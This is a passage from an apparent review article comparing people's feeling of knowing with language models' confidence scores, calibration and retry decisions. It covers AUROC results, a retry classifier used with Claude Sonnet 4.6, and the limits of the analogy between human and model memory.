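In five of the seven, the later score was more informative, as it was for people in Chua and Solinger's study. The two exceptions may be due to chance, since there were only 100 problems. Trinity solved 4% of them, so its AUROCs depend on about four correct answers.

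Most of the models were better at ranking problems by their chances of success than at estimating those chances. Trinity's first score had a calibration error of 0.584. Trinity got so few answers right that an error this large can only come from overconfidence.

Cao and colleagues then used both scores to decide whether to accept an answer from Claude Sonnet 4.6 or have it try again, up to four attempts in all. A classifier trained on the 100 problems made each decision. If there was more than one attempt, a separate model call chose the best without access to the scores. On 1,859 new questions, this raised accuracy from 48.3% to 56.9% with an average of 2.4 attempts. Always generating four attempts and having the model choose among them gave 53.7% and used nearly twice as much compute.

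A test on a separate set of 100 questions was too small to show how much of this gain came from the first score. The full system was right 47% of the time, compared with 45% without the first score and 45.7% with random retries. The margins of error for the first two figures were about ten points either way.

Most of the tasks involved expert-level problems, programming or visual reasoning, not factual recall. One exception was a question about which present-day Vietnamese province was the site of the Ming general Mu Sheng's first major defeat. Claude gave a score of 0.30 before solving and 0.18 afterwards. Its four attempts named four different provinces, and the final step picked the right one, Nam Dinh. The low first score was a useful warning that recall would be difficult, but it couldn't help choose between the four provinces.

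The first score is taken before the model starts, so it is the same for every attempt at a problem. The later score also varied little between attempts at the same problem. Its standard deviation was typically 0.048 within a problem, compared with 0.270 across problems. Both scores may therefore mostly reflect how hard a problem is.

### How the judgments compare

The table compares people's feelings of knowing about general knowledge with three model signals. The human AUROCs come from Koriat and from Norman and colleagues, and the stated-confidence figures come from Zeng and colleagues' tests on SimpleQA.

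| Signal | Timing | Likely basis | AUROC | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's feeling of knowing | after a failed recall | familiarity of the question and how much comes to mind | about 0.55–0.60 | too high when mostly wrong answers come to mind |
| Model's score before solving | before any reasoning | unknown | 0.53–0.82 | too high on problems the model fails |
| Model's stated confidence | usually after the answer | alternatives considered, and partly the subject's fame | 0.61–0.71 | too high for answers the model gets wrong |
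| Model's first-token entropy | as the answer begins | competition between possible first tokens | 0.63–0.83 | low when one wrong start is much the likeliest |

The higher numbers for models don't mean that models judge their memory better than people do. The human figures cover only questions that people had missed, and measure how well their judgments predicted whether they would recognize the answer. The model figures cover right and wrong answers together, including many easy questions that are simple to tell apart from hard ones. Koriat's gamma was likewise lower when he counted only the questions his students had left blank.

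Question difficulty can also inflate the human figures, since someone could do fairly well just by knowing which questions most people find hard. Moran and Whiting, whom Jeripity Venkata cites, argue that question difficulty accounts for most of language models' apparent knowledge about their own answers. Researchers can test this more easily in models, because a model can attempt the same question many times with no memory of earlier attempts.

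A common measure would help. Psychologists often use the ratio

$$M = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'},$$

where *d*′ measures how well someone performs the task and meta-*d*′ measures how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence captures all the information behind the answers, and a lower ratio means that some of it is lost. According to Liu and colleagues, this kind of measure usually requires a fixed set of possible answers. That makes it awkward for open questions but suitable for the multiple-choice stage of a matching test.

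Liu and colleagues conclude that, by such measures, models' judgments of their own performance are generally weak to moderate. They also review studies in which commercial models did better than people on particular tasks, such as predicting the results of American football games, but some of these studies used fewer than 50 examples. Other studies found weaknesses that are less pronounced in people. In one, people adjusted their confidence after the fact to reflect how well they had done, but models had trouble doing so. In another, GPT models largely failed to predict their own later memory performance, though newer models may do better.

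### A shared pattern or only similar outcomes

The main evidence that people and models share a functional pattern comes from recognition. Both can fail to produce an answer that they can complete from a small cue, and both can favour their own wrong answer over the right one. Confidence also tends to rise with the fame of the subject in models and with the familiarity of the question in people. These similarities do not require a shared mechanism. Any memory that stores more than it can reliably retrieve might fail in similar ways, and indirect clues such as familiarity would then be useful to both people and models.

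Some evidence also suggests that models can monitor their internal states. Liu and colleagues describe experiments in which models learned from examples to report on some of their own activations, or detected a concept researchers had inserted into them. But the models could report on only a small part of their activations, and their ability to detect inserted concepts was fragile.

The similarity is weaker in how the judgment is used. Cao and colleagues based their system on a theory that the psychologists Nelson and Narens proposed in 1990, in which a quick feeling of knowing helps a person decide whether to search their memory and when to stop. Hanczakowski and colleagues observed longer searches with familiar photographs, which fits this theory. The nine models that Cao and colleagues tested showed no consistent link between score and reasoning length. After giving a high score, some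 wrote shorter reasoning and others wrote longer reasoning. The researchers had to add a separate classifier before low scores reliably led to more work.

The researchers make modest claims about the analogy. Sok and colleagues present the tip-of-the-tongue state as a motivation for their experiment but do not claim a shared mechanism. *Before the Word* limits the comparison to a pattern of outcomes. It notes that language models have no separate stage for retrieving a word's form, and that the study did not measure a feeling of knowing or test whether the models could access part of a missing name, such as its first letter. Cao and colleagues say that their system is not a literal model of human memory.

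Liu and colleagues discuss a more sceptical view, that models only reproduce patterns from their training data. A model that has read many people hedging about obscure names could learn to do the same without monitoring its memory. That could explain much of what models say about their confidence, including the link with fame. It less naturally explains the results of Sok and colleagues, who never asked the models how sure they were and measured only how confidently they continued each start.

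The evidence that models resemble people is therefore stronger for recognition than for judgment. Koriat's misleading questions suggest a way to test judgment. Researchers could compare questions that a model repeatedly answers wrongly while giving many related details with questions that it declines to answer while giving few. If the model judges by how much it recalls, it should predict that it will recognise more of the correct answers in the first group, even if it does not. If it can detect whether the fact is stored, its predictions should track what it actually recognises in both groups.
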